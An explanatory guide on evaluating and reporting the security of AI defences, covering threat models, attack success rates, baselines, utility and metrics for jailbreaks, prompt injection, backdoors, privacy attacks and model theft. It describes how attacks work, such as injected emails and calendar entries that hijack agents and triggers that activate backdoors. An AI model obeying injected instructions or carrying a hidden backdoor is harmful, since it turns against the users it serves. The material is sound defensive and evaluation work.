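# How to evaluate and report the security of AI defences

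## What a security evaluation of an AI defence measures

A security evaluation of an AI defence measures how much harder the defence makes an AI system to attack. Evaluators attack the system with and without the defence and compare how often they succeed. They also check how much the defence reduces the system's usefulness to ordinary users, since a chatbot that refuses every request is hard to misuse but helps no one. The method comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. Researchers in that field first studied spam filters and image classifiers. They now mostly study language models, which produce text, and agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a browser or an email account.

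### Where a defence can sit

A defence is any measure meant to make attacks fail. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on chatbots and the defences against them, sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Fine-tuning changes the model through further training. A pre-filter screens the user's message before the model receives it. Developers can also put safety rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before every conversation. Other defences act while the model is generating text, for instance by halting it when an unsafe continuation appears. A post-filter blocks or rewrites the finished response.

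An agent also needs protection at the point where it acts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes systems whose designers assume that some attacks on the model will succeed, and so limit the consequences. The designers may divide the work between models with different permissions, or let a model access untrusted data only through a narrow interface.

The same model can be more or less secure depending on the system around it. The AI developer Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Anthropic reported a similar effect for Mythos 5.1. A test result applies to the whole configuration that the evaluators attacked, which the model's name alone does not identify.

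### The main types of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a classifier mislabels it, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Some alterations work in the physical world. For example, researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

Most attacks on language models use the text the model reads. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce what its developer forbids, for example by presenting the request as role-play. In a direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides the application designer's instructions, perhaps to make the model disclose its system prompt. An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email telling the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. *The Attacker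 Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is working against whom. A jailbreaking user works against the developer, and the harm usually falls on the public, whereas someone who sends a malicious email works against the user, who is usually the victim.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. NIST gives the example of datasets published as lists of web addresses, where an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content before anyone downloads it. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger.

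The goal of a privacy attack is to obtain information. Data extraction recovers training text or the contents of a connected database, while membership inference establishes only whether a given record was in the training set. In model theft, which researchers call model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct parts of the model or build a working imitation of it. NIST notes that this is often a step towards other attacks, because knowing a model's internals makes them stronger.

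### Average case and worst case

An ordinary benchmark measures the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. This average is informative as long as future questions resemble the sample. Attackers break that condition because they choose inputs that cause failures.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, so they would rarely distinguish this system from one that never fails. But an attacker who can search for failing inputs needs to find only one.

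For image classifiers, the same authors write the quantity of interest as

average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here x is an ordinary image, y its correct label and f the classifier. L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and D measures how far the altered image x′ is from the original. The attacker must keep this distance within ε. A few hundred or a few thousand images are enough to estimate the outer average. The inner maximum is harder to estimate. Evaluators can seldom compute it exactly, so they run the strongest attack they can devise and use its result as an approximation. No attack can exceed the true maximum, but a weak one can fall far short of it, making the defence look more secure than it is.

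A single successful attack can therefore show that a defence is broken, but no test can prove that it is secure. That would require evidence that no attack works, which Carlini and colleagues call a negative goal. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that the problem arises because security means that certain things will not happen in the future, which nobody can observe. A system with no known flaw may be secure, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

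A formal proof can show that a defence is secure, but only under assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do, as Herley points out. A real attacker may not respect those assumptions. According to NIST, widely used machine learning algorithms also lack the kind of proofs that cryptographers can give for some of their methods.

Failed attacks are evidence that a defence works, but the strength of that evidence depends on who was attacking and how hard they tried. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attempts against an AI assistant did not guarantee that it would withstand a more sophisticated attacker. Earlier, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Testing can still produce a worthwhile result for many systems because, as NIST observes, it can close off many routes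 and raise the effort a successful attack requires beyond what would-be attackers can manage.

### Attack success rate, judge, baseline and utility

Evaluators start with a list of attack goals, which are specific harmful outcomes such as an assistant forwarding a confidential file. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals that the judge counts as achieved. The undefended baseline is the same system under the same test, with only the defence removed. Utility is how well the system does its legitimate work.

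Suppose a team tests an input filter for an email assistant. The team writes 200 attack goals, allows five attempts at each, and gives the assistant 500 legitimate tasks.

| | Undefended baseline | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Attack goals achieved, of 200 | 80 (40%) | 10 (5%) |
| Legitimate tasks completed, of 500 | 450 (90%) | 425 (85%) |

The filter cuts the attack success rate by 35 percentage points and lowers utility by 5 points. Neither figure means much without the other, because a filter that blocked every message would reduce both the attack success rate and utility to zero.

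The ASR also depends on whether successes are counted by goal or by attempt. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines it as successful attempts divided by all attempts. If each of the ten goals in the right-hand column was achieved in exactly one of its five attempts, that formula gives 10 in 1,000, or 1%, while counting by goals gives 5% from the same logs. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines how such procedural choices change the conclusions within a single benchmark. Each failed attack that the judge wrongly counts as a success also inflates the ASR, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes.

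VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports results from Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.8. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 31.5% of attempts against the browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. These are rates per attempt. A stricter measure is the rate per scenario, the share of test environments in which at least one attempt succeeded.

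The baseline in that comparison includes whatever resistance the model acquired in training, so the drop from 31.5% to 0.5% measures only the effect of the safeguards around the model. The older Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of 50.7% without safeguards, but the two models differ in many ways, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of any one defence. For its browser extension, Anthropic charted results for four models, each tested alone, with the old safeguards and with the improved ones. This lets readers separate the gain from a new filter from the gain from a new model. Readers also have to check whether a higher score is better or worse. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score, on which higher is better, whereas a lower ASR is better.

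### Three claims that reports confuse

A low attack success rate (ASR) can support the claim that a particular set of attacks failed, that the defence improves on having no defence, or that the system is secure enough to deploy. These claims need different evidence, but reports often use evidence for one to support another.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. They imagine a team that tries two jailbreak methods on one system and records success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The statement that the first method succeeded more often in this test is descriptive. TheVIEW that it would also do better on other requests is inferential, because it generalises from the cases tried to a wider population. The claim that it is superior is evaluative, and also needs an argument that success rate is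 the right thing to measure. They compare this to a drug trial in which 65% of treated patients and 40% of the others survive three years. Those survival rates don't measure side effects or price, so they don't show on their own that the drug is better overall.

The claim that a set of attacks failed is descriptive. It holds for the attacks, configuration and judge used in that test. The claim that a filter improves on no defence is usually inferential, because people want to know whether it will help against future attacks. To support that inference, the attack success rates (ASRs) with and without the filter must estimate the same thing, with the same range of goals, criterion of success and conditions for the attacker. Comparing an email filter that faced one attempt per goal with a baseline that faced five would be a mismatch, like comparing two-year survival in one group of a drug trial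 with three-year survival in the other. Chouldechova and colleagues find that such mismatches are common in published ASR comparisons.

Deciding whether a system is secure enough to deploy requires a value judgement as well as an attack success rate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. If that rate held in use, an agent that encountered 10,000 malicious web pages would be compromised by about 100 of them. That might be tolerable for an agent that only summarises pages for its user, but probably not for one that can make payments. Willison advises against production systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage. NIST declines to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends too much on the application.

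A headline can turn a result on particular attacks into a broader claim about security. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on an ASR of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The same article reports that 2.0% of attacks on the model succeeded within 15 attempts in a general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. Both are descriptive results for particular sets of attacks, and neither is nearly enough to support the word "solved".

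### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, which a program can check. But a language model produces free text, and its developer's aim is something like "do not help people cause harm". Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that whether an attack on such a model has succeeded is now partly a matter of opinion. Even people struggle to judge this, since a non-expert cannot easily tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

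The limits on the attacker are also less clear for text than for images. Image researchers commonly allow a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel, so every defence faces the same bounded problem. Text attacks have no agreed equivalent, and the attacker may write anything. Some attacks therefore succeed only trivially. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output without exposing a new weakness.

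Attacks on language models are also harder to search for. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker with access to an image model can calculate which small change to each pixel raises the error most, and repeat. Text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and the same calculation is much less reliable at identifying which changes will help. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, a well-known attack of this type, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. They found human attackers more effective than existing automated methods, and their own evaluation included a contest with over 500 participants. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence that the defence works than a comparable failure on images, because the search may have missed a successful attack.

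Rando and colleagues report a contrary view that stopping a jailbreak may be conceptually simpler than securing a classifier, because the defender only has to prevent one behaviour in every context, while a classifier must label every image correctly. This may make a good defence easier to design, but it does little to help the evaluator, who still has to define the behaviour and search for an input that produces it.

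### The order of work

Evaluators first state the claim they will test, including the attacker and the system it covers. Carlini and colleagues warn that without a stated threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can do), a claim about a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. The claim determines the metrics for attacks and for utility. Next, evaluators test the undefended system as a baseline, because an attack that fails there reveals nothing about the defence when it also fails on the defended system. They then build and run attacks suited to the defence, judge the outcomes and calculate the statistics, including the uncertainty. If the claim covers several attack types, they combine the results only after each type has a sound figure of its own. Finally, they write the report, which needs a date and an exact description of the system because new attacks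 and later changes to the model can overturn the findings.

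## Stating the security claim and choosing which attacks to cover

The claim that a defence "resists prompt injection" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who is attacking, what they want, how many attempts they get, or how often they can succeed before the claim is false.

Take a hypothetical office assistant, an agent that reads its user's email and files and can send messages. Its developers add a filter that screens all text entering the model. They could turn their vague aim into this claim:

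> The attacker is an outsider who can email the user or share files with them. The attacker knows how the filter works but sees only the assistant's outputs, and has one attempt at each goal. Such an attacker will make the assistant send an unauthorised message or disclose a confidential file for at most 5% of goals.

The claim now specifies an asset (the user's messages and files), an attacker, the attacker's access and knowledge, a limit of one attempt, and a tolerated failure rate, so a test can prove it false.

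Chouldechova and colleagues give a formal version for jailbreaks. Their threat model has three parts: a success criterion s, a distribution D of harmful requests that attackers might pursue, and conditions C, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. For a single attempt, the quantity to estimate is

α = probability that s(R, P) = 1, for a request P drawn from D and an attack run under C

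where R is the system's response, and s equals 1 if that response is truly undesirable. The same form fits the office assistant if P is an attack goal and R is whatever the assistant does. The developers' claim is then that α is at most 0.05. Evaluators can't observe s or D directly, so a judge stands in for s and a written list of goals stands in for D.

A precisely defined criterion can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". For the office assistant, a less obvious mistake would be to count every malicious email that passes the filter as a successful attack, because the email does not harm the user if the model does not act on it.

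The claim also needs to define the asset clearly. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) aim to protect an agent's consequential actions, such as payments, and the confidentiality of the data it can reach. They trust the system prompt and the user's own messages, and distrust everything else the agent reads, including files, tool results and stored memory. They acknowledge two gaps, which are that a user may paste in a stranger's text and that a poisoned document may produce a misleading summary without triggering any action. A defence could do well in their test and still let that summary through, so "resists prompt injection" would be too broad a claim.

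### What the attacker can see and change

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output. With black-box access and scores, the attacker can only send inputs and receive the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. With black-box access and outputs only, the attacker receives just the finished text.

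Scores help an attacker because they reveal partial progress. Suppose a change of wording cuts the probability of a refusal from 99% to 90%. The model will probably still refuse, but an attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped and can build on it. Xu and colleagues say this feedback is why score-based methods are prominent among published jailbreaks.

Attackers who can't see a model's scores can still develop an attack on a model with public weights and then try it on the closed one, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks. A claim that assumes the attacker sees only outputs should therefore state whether the attacker may practise on other models. It should usually allow this, since anyone can download such a model.

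Agents complicate this scheme. An attacker who plants instructions in an email may never see the assistant's reply and learn only whether the file they tried to steal arrives. But if the assistant is a commercial product, they can open an account and practise the attack on it.

White-box tests are useful even when no real attacker would have the weights, because they approximate the worst case. They don't replace other tests, because attacks that use the model's internals to calculate changes to the input work poorly on text. Nasr and colleagues therefore generally recommend methods that work directly on the wording. Testers with full access should try both kinds of attack.

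The claim must also cover what the attacker can change. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model itself, the queries, and outside resources that the model reads. In their jailbreak tests, Xu and colleagues assume that attackers can't see the training data, fine-tune the model or write the opening words of its answer. Those limits suit an ordinary chatbot user but not a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning can remove its refusals.

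### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the defence

Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on cryptography. If a defence fails once someone learns its design, a good result against uninformed attackers shows only how well the developers have kept the design secret. AI developers can't count on that secrecy. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

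An attacker can know how a defence works without being able to change it. In the threat model of Narisetty and colleagues, the attacker knows the rules that limit the agent's actions but cannot alter the model's weights or the software that enforces those rules. Passwords and cryptographic keys can also stay secret from the attacker, since the operator can replace them after a leak. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

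Many real attackers know little about their target, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that need no inside knowledge as the most practical. Evaluators can therefore report a second figure for uninformed attackers. That figure may better reflect the attacks the system faces now, but it stops being useful once somebody publishes the design or works it out.

### Budget and tolerated failure rate

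Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographic sense. A developer may still assume a smaller attack budget, for instance because the service blocks accounts after repeated violations, but the security claim then covers only attackers who stay within that budget.

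The number of attempts an attacker gets can greatly affect the success rate. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, against adaptive prompt injection in coding environments. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Claiming a success rate of "under 5%" for that model would be accurate for a single attempt but would badly understate a persistent attacker's success. The office assistant's claim is modest because it covers only one attempt per goal.

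The tolerated failure rate should depend on how much damage failures would cause. If the assistant's operator expects 40 malicious emails a year and could cope with two unauthorised messages, the limit is 5%. This calculation is rough, since an attacker who finds an email that works will probably send it again, but it ties the limit to consequences. Developers should set the limit before the test so that they can't choose one to fit the result. A claim in this form resembles the safeguard requirements in the UK AI Security Institute's principles.

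### The coverage table

A single claim rarely covers every way of attacking a system. Evaluators can list the possibilities in a coverage table, with one row for each attack type. This one is for the hypothetical office assistant:

| Attack type | Entry point | Attacker's access | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection, to cause an action | Incoming email, shared files | Places text; sees outputs only | Unauthorised messages, leaked files | Test |
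| Jailbreak | User's chat | Sends queries; sees outputs only | Forbidden content, such as a phishing campaign | Test |
| Data extraction | User's chat | Sends queries; sees outputs only | Disclosure of text the user has no right to see | Test |
| Indirect prompt injection, to disrupt service | Incoming email, shared files | Places text; sees outputs only | Stalled assistant, high running costs | Omit: a time limit stops long tasks |
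| Data or model poisoning | Supplier's training process | Changes training data or weights | Harmful behaviour when a trigger appears | Omit: the team can't inspect training; request evidence from the supplier |
| Model extraction | Programming interface | Sends very many queries | An imitation of the supplier's model | Omit: the supplier bears the loss and tests for it |

Some attacks could fit more than one row. An injected email that makes the assistant leak a file is both a prompt injection and a breach of confidentiality. The evaluators need a rule that puts each attack in only one row, or they will count some successes twice. Here they classify attacks by route, so any attack that arrives by email or shared file counts as indirect prompt injection.

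The user's task can matter as much as the entry point. Narisetty and colleagues attacked a small, undefended agent in three simulated settings. Attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time in a workplace messaging setting and 19.0% of the time in banking, but never in an office setting with email and a calendar. In one office task, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments. The agent read a malicious instruction in a calendar entry, ignored it and gave the summary. In the other two settings, the user's tasks already involved actions such as sending money, and Narisetty and colleagues think the agent carried out the attackers' instructions along with those actions. Evaluators who tested the office assistant only on reading tasks might wrongly conclude that it needs no defence against injection.

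A row can also conceal narrow testing. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven kinds by their main mechanism:

- using the model's scores or internals to guide the search
- making small edits to the text, such as reordering words
- having another language model write and refine the attack
- steering the model gradually over several turns
- exploiting a particular model's weaknesses, such as poor handling of some languages
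- applying persuasion strategies devised by people
- mutating complete, ready-made prompts

A hundred jailbreak attempts that are all variations of one template cover only one of these seven. Evaluators can show this by splitting the jailbreak row into sub-rows.

### Choosing rows and recording omissions

Few teams can test every attack, so most have to rank attacks by how plausible they are and how much damage they would do. Vassilev and colleagues describe risk in the same two terms, as the extent of a threat and the severity of the outcome.

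An attack's plausibility depends partly on what the attacker needs. Poisoning a supplier's training data takes more preparation and luck than sending an email, which anyone can do. Plausibility also depends on whether the attack has worked before. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, and grades each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as having worked in a research or academic setting, which is weaker evidence than use in a real incident.

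Incidents can also show which techniques matter most. MITRE (2026) mapped behaviour around OpenClaw, an agent platform that can act without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques and drew the resulting attack flow. Its researchers used this to identify "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. These are good candidates for the first rows, since a defence that stops one may block several routes.

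The damage an attack can cause depends on what the agent can do. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, the evaluation should cover the attack even if researchers have shown it only in a laboratory.

Rows for untested attacks should stay in the table, with the reasons for omitting the tests. Otherwise readers may assume the system is safe from those attacks, when their success rates are unknown. Narisetty and colleagues reported that they left out a fourth setting, travel, because the small agent fell into very long loops there. A good reason is also specific enough for readers to tell when it no longer applies. For example, the office assistant's developers can ignore attacks that stall the assistant only while the time limit remains in place.

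### Using public catalogues to find gaps

Evaluators can check their table against published lists of attacks. For each listed attack, they record whether a row covers it, they left it out for a stated reason, or they had overlooked it.

NIST's taxonomy is convenient for this because each class of attack has an identifier. Vassilev and colleagues group the classes by whether the attacker wants to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, with misuse as a further category for generative AI. Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, appears under the first three. A team that had thought only about leaked files would notice that injections can also disrupt a service, for example with an instruction to carry out a slow task before answering. The taxonomy leaves out conventional cyberattacks on the platform that hosts a model, but a conventional attack, such as guessing the password to the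 user's mailbox, can bypass the assistant's defences.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new edition of its Top 10 for large language model applications in August 2026. SC Media gives the categories in order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
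7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The ten OWASP categories can't simply become ten rows, because the list mixes attacks with weaknesses and consequences. Excessive agency, for example, means an agent has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, which makes attacks more damaging. Misinformation can occur without an attacker. OWASP (2026) links its categories to the NIST and MITRE frameworks, so a team can trace a broad risk to the specific attacks that might cause it.

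ATLAS is more detailed and changes faster. Its version 5.0.0, from September 2025, contained 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, and that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Slower publications can change too. In June 2025, NIST announced an error in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, on a page that holds part of the index of identifiers. Evaluators should therefore record the version of each catalogue and the date they consulted it.

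### Why a catalogue is not a probability distribution

A catalogue lists attacks that are possible or important, but not the share of future attacks that will be of each kind, which the distribution D in the formal claim would require. If ATLAS contains five techniques of one kind and one of another, its editors may just have divided the first kind more finely.

Rankings don't supply the missing probabilities either. OWASP ranked prompt injection first in 2026, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP argues that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases and the counts understate the risk. That is plausible, but it means the ranking depends partly on expert judgement. The incident counts depend on existing defences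 and on what victims choose to report. A team that wants to test against a realistic mix of attacks needs evidence from its own system, such as logs of attempted attacks, and even that mix will change as attackers respond to the defence.

### Keeping some attacks for the final test

A defence tuned against a known set of attacks tends to do well on that set. Nasr and colleagues tested RPO, which optimises a protective prompt against previously generated attacks. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its attempts came closer to success, and it achieved an attack success rate of 98%.

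To detect this problem, evaluators should set some attacks aside before the developers start tuning. A random split is often too easy, because a filter tuned on one jailbreak may recognise another from the same template. It is better to hold back every attack that uses a given mechanism, such as all multi-turn jailbreaks, and every attack through one entry point if there are enough entry points.

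Someone outside the development team should keep the held-out attacks and use them only in the final test. If the developers change the defence in response to the results, the next test will need new held-out attacks. These attacks are still static, so they show whether a defence copes with unfamiliar attacks but not how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

### Raw counts for the office assistant

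In the hypothetical evaluation, the team writes 100 goals for each of its three chosen attack types, and the filter's developers see none of the goals in advance. The team makes one attempt at each goal and gives the assistant 200 harmless tasks. It runs every attempt and task both with and without the filter.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection: goals achieved, of 100 | 40 | 4 |
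| Jailbreaks: goals achieved, of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Data extraction: goals achieved, of 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless tasks completed, of 200 | 160 | 148 |

The developers' claim concerns outsiders, so only the injection results are relevant to it. Four successes in 100 are within the 5% limit, but two more would have exceeded it. In the other two attack types the attacker is the user, so each needs a separate claim. The filter halved the number of successful jailbreaks. It made no difference to data extraction, but the assistant already resisted 98 of the 100 attempts, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The assistant also completed 12 fewer harmless tasks with the filter on. The evaluators chose to use equal numbers of goals for the three attacks, which doesn't imply that the attacks are equally common.

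## Choosing metrics for each attack type and for the defence's costs

The office assistant's evaluators used one metric, the share of goals achieved, for injection, jailbreaks and data extraction. That works because each of those attacks has a goal that the attacker either reaches or doesn't. Attacks on image classifiers, training data and the model itself need other metrics, and none of these metrics measures the defence's drawbacks for its users.

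### A metric for each attack type

For evasion attacks on an image classifier, the usual metric is accuracy under attack at a stated perturbation size. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a guide to a software library for testing models, distinguishes two versions:

robust accuracy = images labelled correctly after the attack ÷ all images

adversarial accuracy = images labelled correctly after the attack ÷ images labelled correctly before it

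Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack. After the attack, it still labels 630 of those 900 correctly, but none of the other 100. Its robust accuracy is 63% (630 of 1,000) and its adversarial accuracy is 70% (630 of 900), so comparing one defence's robust accuracy with another's adversarial accuracy is unfair. The main weakness of either figure is that it holds for only one attack at one perturbation size. The HEART guide recommends measuring performance as a function of the attacker's effort, for example at several perturbation sizes.

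For jailbreaks, the metric is the ASR per goal, or goals achieved divided by goals attempted. Some researchers count by attempt instead. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) describes a third method, which counts a goal as achieved if any variant of the attack succeeds. Luo and Han give competing attacks the same number of queries per goal and count the goal as achieved if any query succeeds. The number of queries matters even for plain harmful requests, which achieved 58% of goals against Vicuna, an open model, with 5 queries per goal and 98% with 80.

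This metric's main weakness is that it counts all successful attacks equally, even though jailbreaks can make a model much less capable. The Anthropic study *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two jailbreak techniques on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one technique and 32.3% with the other.

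For prompt injection, evaluators should count completed harmful actions:

ASR = runs in which the harmful action took place ÷ attacked runs

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) designs each attack to leave a distinctive trace, such as a particular file or network event. After each run, its benchmark determines whether the attack succeeded by checking for the trace, without using the defence's own alerts. This method misses harms that leave no trace, such as a misleading summary.

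*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) instead counts an attack as successful when it gets past a detector. This isolates the detector's errors but doesn't measure whether the attack caused any harm.

A backdoor test needs two figures. One is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The other is the backdoor's success rate:

backdoor success = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output ÷ triggered inputs tested

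The test should leave out inputs for which the attacker's chosen output is already correct. Clean accuracy matters because a defence could remove the backdoor by retraining the model so heavily that it no longer does its ordinary work. The main weakness is that evaluators can test only triggers they know about, often ones they planted themselves.

Membership inference should be measured by the true positive rate (TPR) at a very low false positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, and the FPR is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly identifies as training data. Average accuracy is misleading for this attack. On a test with equal numbers of training records and other records, an attacker who recognises 1% of training records with certainty and guesses about everything else is right 50.25% of the time, which looks harmless.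 But at an FPR of 0.1%, the same attacker has a TPR of about 1.1%, eleven times what guessing would achieve. However, this metric needs a lot of data. With 1,000 non-training records, an FPR of 0.1% allows only one false positive, so one unusual record can change the result.

For model theft, the metric is fidelity for a given number of queries:

fidelity after q queries = test inputs on which the copy and the original agree ÷ test inputs

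Two models that are each right on 95% of inputs must agree on at least 90% of them, even if neither is a copy of the other. Evaluators should therefore compare the copy's fidelity (how often it agrees with the original) with that of a model trained without access to the original. They should also report fidelity at several query budgets. Dividing it by the number of queries would be misleading, because each further query usually adds less. Fidelity is hardest to measure for free text, where two answers can use different words and mean the same thing.

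### Why these numbers do not share a scale

Most of these metrics are percentages, but the same percentage can mean different things. For a ten-class image classifier, 5% accuracy under attack is worse than guessing, while a 5% ASR for jailbreaks may be a good result. A 5% TPR for membership inference, at an FPR of 0.1%, means the attacker does 50 times better than chance.

| Attack type | Metric | Better for the defender | Result without a real attack |
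|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Accuracy under attack | Higher | Clean accuracy |
| Jailbreak | ASR per goal | Lower | ASR of plain harmful requests |
| Prompt injection | Completed harmful actions | Lower | Usually near zero |
| Backdoor | Backdoor success | Lower | How often a clean model gives the chosen output |
| Membership inference | TPR at a fixed FPR | Lower | The same as the FPR |
| Model theft | Fidelity after q queries | Lower | Agreement with an independently trained model |

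The units also differ between rows. A percentage point may refer to images, goals, agent runs or people's records, and the harm from each can be trivial or severe. Subtracting the result without an attack would give the rows a common starting point, but it wouldn't make a mislabelled image equivalent to a stolen file.

### Usefulness with and without an attack

Evaluators can measure an agent's utility by counting the tasks it completes, as with the office assistant. A chatbot's tasks often have no clear point of completion, so Luo and Han use a win rate, which measures how often a judging model prefers the chatbot's answers to those of a reference model. They adjust this rate for answer length.

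Utility can separate defences with similar attack success rates. Kashyap and colleagues compared Argus, which monitors an agent's actions at the operating-system level, with CaMeL, which restricts the agent's tool calls. On an agent running GPT-5.1, attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time without a defence, 45.2% with CaMeL and 38.9% with Argus. The agent completed 98.4% of tasks without a defence, 77.0% with CaMeL and 98.2% with Argus. The two defences differed by six points in attack success rate but by 21 points in utility. Kashyap and colleagues designed both Argus and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

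Evaluators should also measure utility while an attack is under way. A defence that shuts down the whole session at the first sign of an injection may prevent the harm, but it loses the user's work and lets an attacker stop the agent by planting text. Argus ends only the offending process, so the agent can try another way of finishing the task.

Separate figures for utility and ASR under attack don't show how often the user's task and the attack both succeed in the same run. Suppose an agent completes the user's task in 80 of 100 attacked runs and the attacker succeeds in 30. The agent could have completed the task without the attack succeeding in anywhere from 50 to 70 runs. Evaluators should count those runs directly. A single score that balances utility against security, like the one in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), doesn't provide this count.

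### Refusing harmless requests

A defence's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests it blocks, so it depends on which requests the evaluators choose. One detector that Shire and Kim tested had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) But the same detector blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related topics.

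Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for the detectors they had trained themselves, and no detector reached an F1 of 0.95 while blocking at most 10% of the difficult texts. They had chosen those texts to provoke errors, so the results don't estimate how often users would be refused. A report needs one FPR for ordinary requests and another for harmless requests that resemble attacks. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives both for a jailbreak filter, which blocked 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests from a benchmark designed to provoke refusals. The filter cut the ASR on one set of jailbreaks from 29.3% to 10.0%.

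Real traffic is the best source for the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on a month of Anthropic's production traffic without affecting users, and the classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests. The flagged requests include any real attacks, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of requests.

Agents pass through many checks in one task, so errors accumulate. If errors were independent, a filter with a 1% FPR that screens 20 tool outputs per task would interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of injection detectors, therefore also reports the share of tasks with at least one flagged output.

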